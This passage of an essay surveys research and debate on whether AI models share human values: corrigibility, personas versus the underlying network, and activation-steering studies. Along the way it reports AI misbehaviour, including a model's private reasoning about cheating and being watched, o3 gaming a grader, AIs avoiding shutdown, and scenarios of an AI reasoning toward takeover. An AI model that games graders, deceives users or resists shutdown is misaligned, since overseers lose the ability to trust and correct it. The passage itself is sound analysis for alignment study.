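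Carlsmith's third argument is for judging likeness by a system's overall behaviour rather than its circuits. Human choices also come from a tangle of heuristics. An image classifier can recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs even though it works differently from a human eye and brain, and even though someone can design an image that fools it but not a person.

This seems right about what ultimately matters, but a system's circuits are still useful evidence about what it will do next. The two networks that produced the same image of a skull looked equally good until somebody changed a weight. Carlsmith similarly concedes that people would be more confident in a classifier if they knew it recognized cats the same way humans do.

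### How much strangeness is safe

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that people would find strange motives in current models if they really understood them. In a December 2025 talk, he read from the private reasoning of an OpenAI model that was considering whether to cheat. The reasoning repeats phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade" between more readable remarks about who might be watching. He finds this creepy, though he isn't sure how to interpret it.

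Carlsmith mainly argues that strange motives need not be disastrous, because how closely an AI's values must match human ones depends on its job. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign AI" for a system that people would trust to run the whole future without accepting correction. A small error in such a system's values could be catastrophic, because it would search an enormous range of possible worlds for the one that scored highest. Carlsmith accepts this for the sake of argument, but thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to resist correction or seize power, a property researchers call corrigibility.

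He illustrates the difference with two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training. If each AI uses its concept to reject dishonest actions, the second may still reject every dishonest action that matters. Likewise, Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as lying, and both can still be trustworthy at work. Rejecting lies is also different from trying to minimize them. An honest person won't tell a lie now even if refusing means she will tell five lies later.

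The tolerance has limits, because an AI that also pursues a long-term goal has a reason to look for harmful plans that its rules don't forbid. For example, an AI that wouldn't lie might find a way to take control without lying. Carlsmith treats this as one of the main difficulties with corrigibility and notes that it would arise even for an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty. He also calls relying on powerful AIs with alien motives "extremely scary".

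Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slightly wrong goals lead to terrible futures, but Carlsmith says nobody has given a comparable argument that slightly wrong rules lead to a takeover. His criticism of their case for doom is fair, but it is less helpful to anyone who hopes that AI will share human values. An assistant could follow instructions safely out of something like "schmonesty", a slightly wrong version of honesty, without caring about honesty or kindness at all.

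### The network and the character

The arguments so far treat an AI as one thing with one set of motives, but the network may differ from the Assistant, the character it produces. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects a character, and their best evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for also began to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. They compare this to the difference between a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play and a child who learns to bully by being praised for real bullying. The code is nearly the same in both sets of training examples, but it suggests a malicious author only when the user didn't ask for it to be insecure.

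On this account, human text supplies whole characters as well as concepts. In these characters, knowing a value, acting on it and caring about it go together, because people wrote about them that way. A network that produces a kind character would have to produce someone who is moved by other people's troubles, or the character would be unconvincing. The drunk in the footnote can also be read differently, as a character who is drunk in the story even though the network isn't. If the character's words control a bank account or a medicine cabinet, its kindness or malice has real effects whatever the network is like.

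How far anyone can rely on the Assistant character depends on what else is in the network. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own.

An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears. Suppose a network can produce Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then deceive users even though neither character lied.

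One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences show up in text outside its own replies. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained network typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. A network with its own preferences that resemble the Assistant's (a "shoggoth") would explain this, but so would a network that only simulates characters (an "operating system") in which the Assistant's traits leak into other text.

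Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its internal activity that predicted how much it favoured each task. When they added this direction to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other, the chance that the model chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%.

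Gilg and colleagues then instructed the model to play an evil character. Harmless tasks had scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones along this direction for the ordinary Assistant, but harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher for the evil character. The network seems to use some of the same machinery to value things for both characters, and the character determines which things score well. They also looked for a preference that stayed the same under every character, as one might expect of a shoggoth, and found no clear sign of one.

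The result may not extend to larger models. In Qwen-3.5-122B, steering along the same kind of direction had no comparable effect, and a direction found for the Assistant carried almost no information about the preferences of a version the researchers had trained to be a sadist. A larger network may have enough capacity to represent its characters' preferences separately.

Of the two, the network is the better candidate for knowing a value, since it has to understand honesty to write either an honest character or a dishonest one. But it is a poor candidate for acting on a value, because it will write both. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report a similar argument from David Chalmers, who rejects the model itself as the mind partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. They themselves favour other candidates: the model as it runs in a single conversation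 and two kinds of entity defined partly by a persona.

A character can choose consistently, which makes it a better candidate for acting on a value and perhaps for caring about one. Its values can also survive some pressure. According to Beckmann and Butlin, a helpful assistant that is only playing Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the part does not. The first case resembles an actor who keeps her own values while playing a villain. The second has no close human parallel, because a person's character rarely changes that much within a day.

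The character a system adopts can also be easy to change. Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They changed only the stored activity from the model's earlier replies, by about 15%, and asked it who it was. It called itself a language model in all ten trials, but without the edit it had said "ghost in the machine" every time.

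### Critics of relying on the character

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the account of characters for today's models but expects it to fail for superintelligence. Human text contains no real examples of a benevolent superintelligence, so the network would have to extrapolate while undergoing heavy reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming and mathematics, which is nothing like how a person grows up. The essay argues that the character's values would therefore develop differently from a person's, even if they started out the same.

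A comment on the forum version of the post by Marks and colleagues quotes the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* to describe how this might happen. In the scenario, training a model to complete tasks gradually distorts the character's concepts, so that a false statement no longer counts as dishonest if it is a convenient turn of phrase, or being helpful matters more than being honest. The commenter agreed with a description of the result as something that grew out of the Assistant but resembles no character in the original text, much as a bat's wing and a whale's flipper grew out of the same ancestral limb.

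Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training would give a network more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character. They had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

### A model that has always been kind

Suppose a model that helps run a care home was kind in all 3,000 of its tests, which involved comforting frightened residents, breaking bad news gently and calling a nurse when one was needed. If the tests were a random sample of such situations, the model's failure rate in them is probably below 0.1%. That estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of situation. For example, a company might invent a headset that makes people feel perfectly content, and residents who wear it might stop asking for their friends and families. The model would then have to decide how much they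 should use it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the model's drives to have matched kindness only because contentment, gratitude and well-being had always gone together, and the headset separates them. The model might leave everyone in headsets all day or do something stranger, since their argument doesn't establish which drive it has. Carlsmith would think a reasonable decision more likely, but he would be less confident the further the situation was from the training. He would care most about whether the model stopped when the staff told it to. Marks and colleagues would ask what a conscientious carer would do, and would expect mistakes to look like human failings or gaps in the network's ability.

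Researchers could separate these views by looking for a pattern across many decisions. A single decision about headsets wouldn't be enough, because kind people would disagree about it too. The cases could set a resident's well-being against her gratitude, against a high rating from her family, and against the manager's instructions. If the model has a roughly human concept of kindness, its errors should cluster in cases that people also find hard. If it has a different drive, it should keep erring towards the same thing, such as gratitude, even in cases people find easy. And if its kindness belongs to a character, changing the character should change the pattern.

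The late version of o3 in the earlier experiment shows the second pattern, since whether it kept its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A grader's approval is also a goal people can easily understand, which fits Carlsmith's 2025 observation that AIs had so far misbehaved for fairly intelligible reasons, such as to finish a task or avoid shutdown.

These tests have two weaknesses. A model that was only pretending to be kind would try to pass them, and a care home doesn't offer the options a far more capable system would have. Carlsmith proposes making models more capable only in settings where they can't do serious harm, then testing them thoroughly before giving them more freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have more options.

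In his December talk, Carlsmith said he would move towards their view if a model reasoned that it is an alien, that its ideal world would be worthless to humans, and that it should therefore take over. He said nobody had seen this yet, although models were probably close to being capable of it. Its absence is some evidence against a model that secretly plans to take over. It is much weaker evidence against the comparison with evolution, because people who use contraception are just using a new option to do what they want, without first reasoning that they are betraying their genes.

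### Where the substrate comes in

In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would draw different lessons from kindergarten than a child would, because of its "radically different architecture and origin". They say children learn kindness because their brains come with a complex set of drives that respond to lessons in particular ways. They cite the Soviet Union's failure to raise perfectly selfless citizens as evidence that upbringing can't override those drives. The argument depends on differences in innate drives and the learning process rather than in substrate, so it would apply equally to a network of living cells that lacked a child's drives.

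In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the writer Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky why an AI wouldn't come to accept moral rules as its own, as most children do. Alexander wondered whether evolution had prepared children to take reward and punishment as moral lessons, while an AI would learn only to comply on the surface. Yudkowsky replied that this was one of several things that would go wrong, and that getting one or even three of them right would not be enough.

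A comment on Carlsmith's essay suggests that people find it rewarding to think of themselves as good, so a rule such as "don't lie" becomes part of what they want to be. An AI trained mainly on results might instead learn the rule as an external limit on its plans and keep looking for ways around it. This suggestion is close to Byrnes's view of innate social drives.

The claim that a system is unlikely to care in exactly the right way doesn't depend on its substrate. Carlsmith points out that the usual arguments for this claim also apply between people. If slightly wrong values ruin the future when someone pursues them with unlimited power, then Sally should fear a future that Bob controls, since his values differ slightly from hers. He acknowledges the obvious reply that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another. If so, the substrate affects the size of the error,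 but there is some error whenever one mind learns its values from another.

Part of the worry about superintelligence also applies to biological minds. A commenter on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* notes that people who made themselves vastly more intelligent would also have no kind superintelligence to imitate, and might lose some of their values in the process. Evolution likewise failed to make creatures with biological brains care about what it was selecting for.
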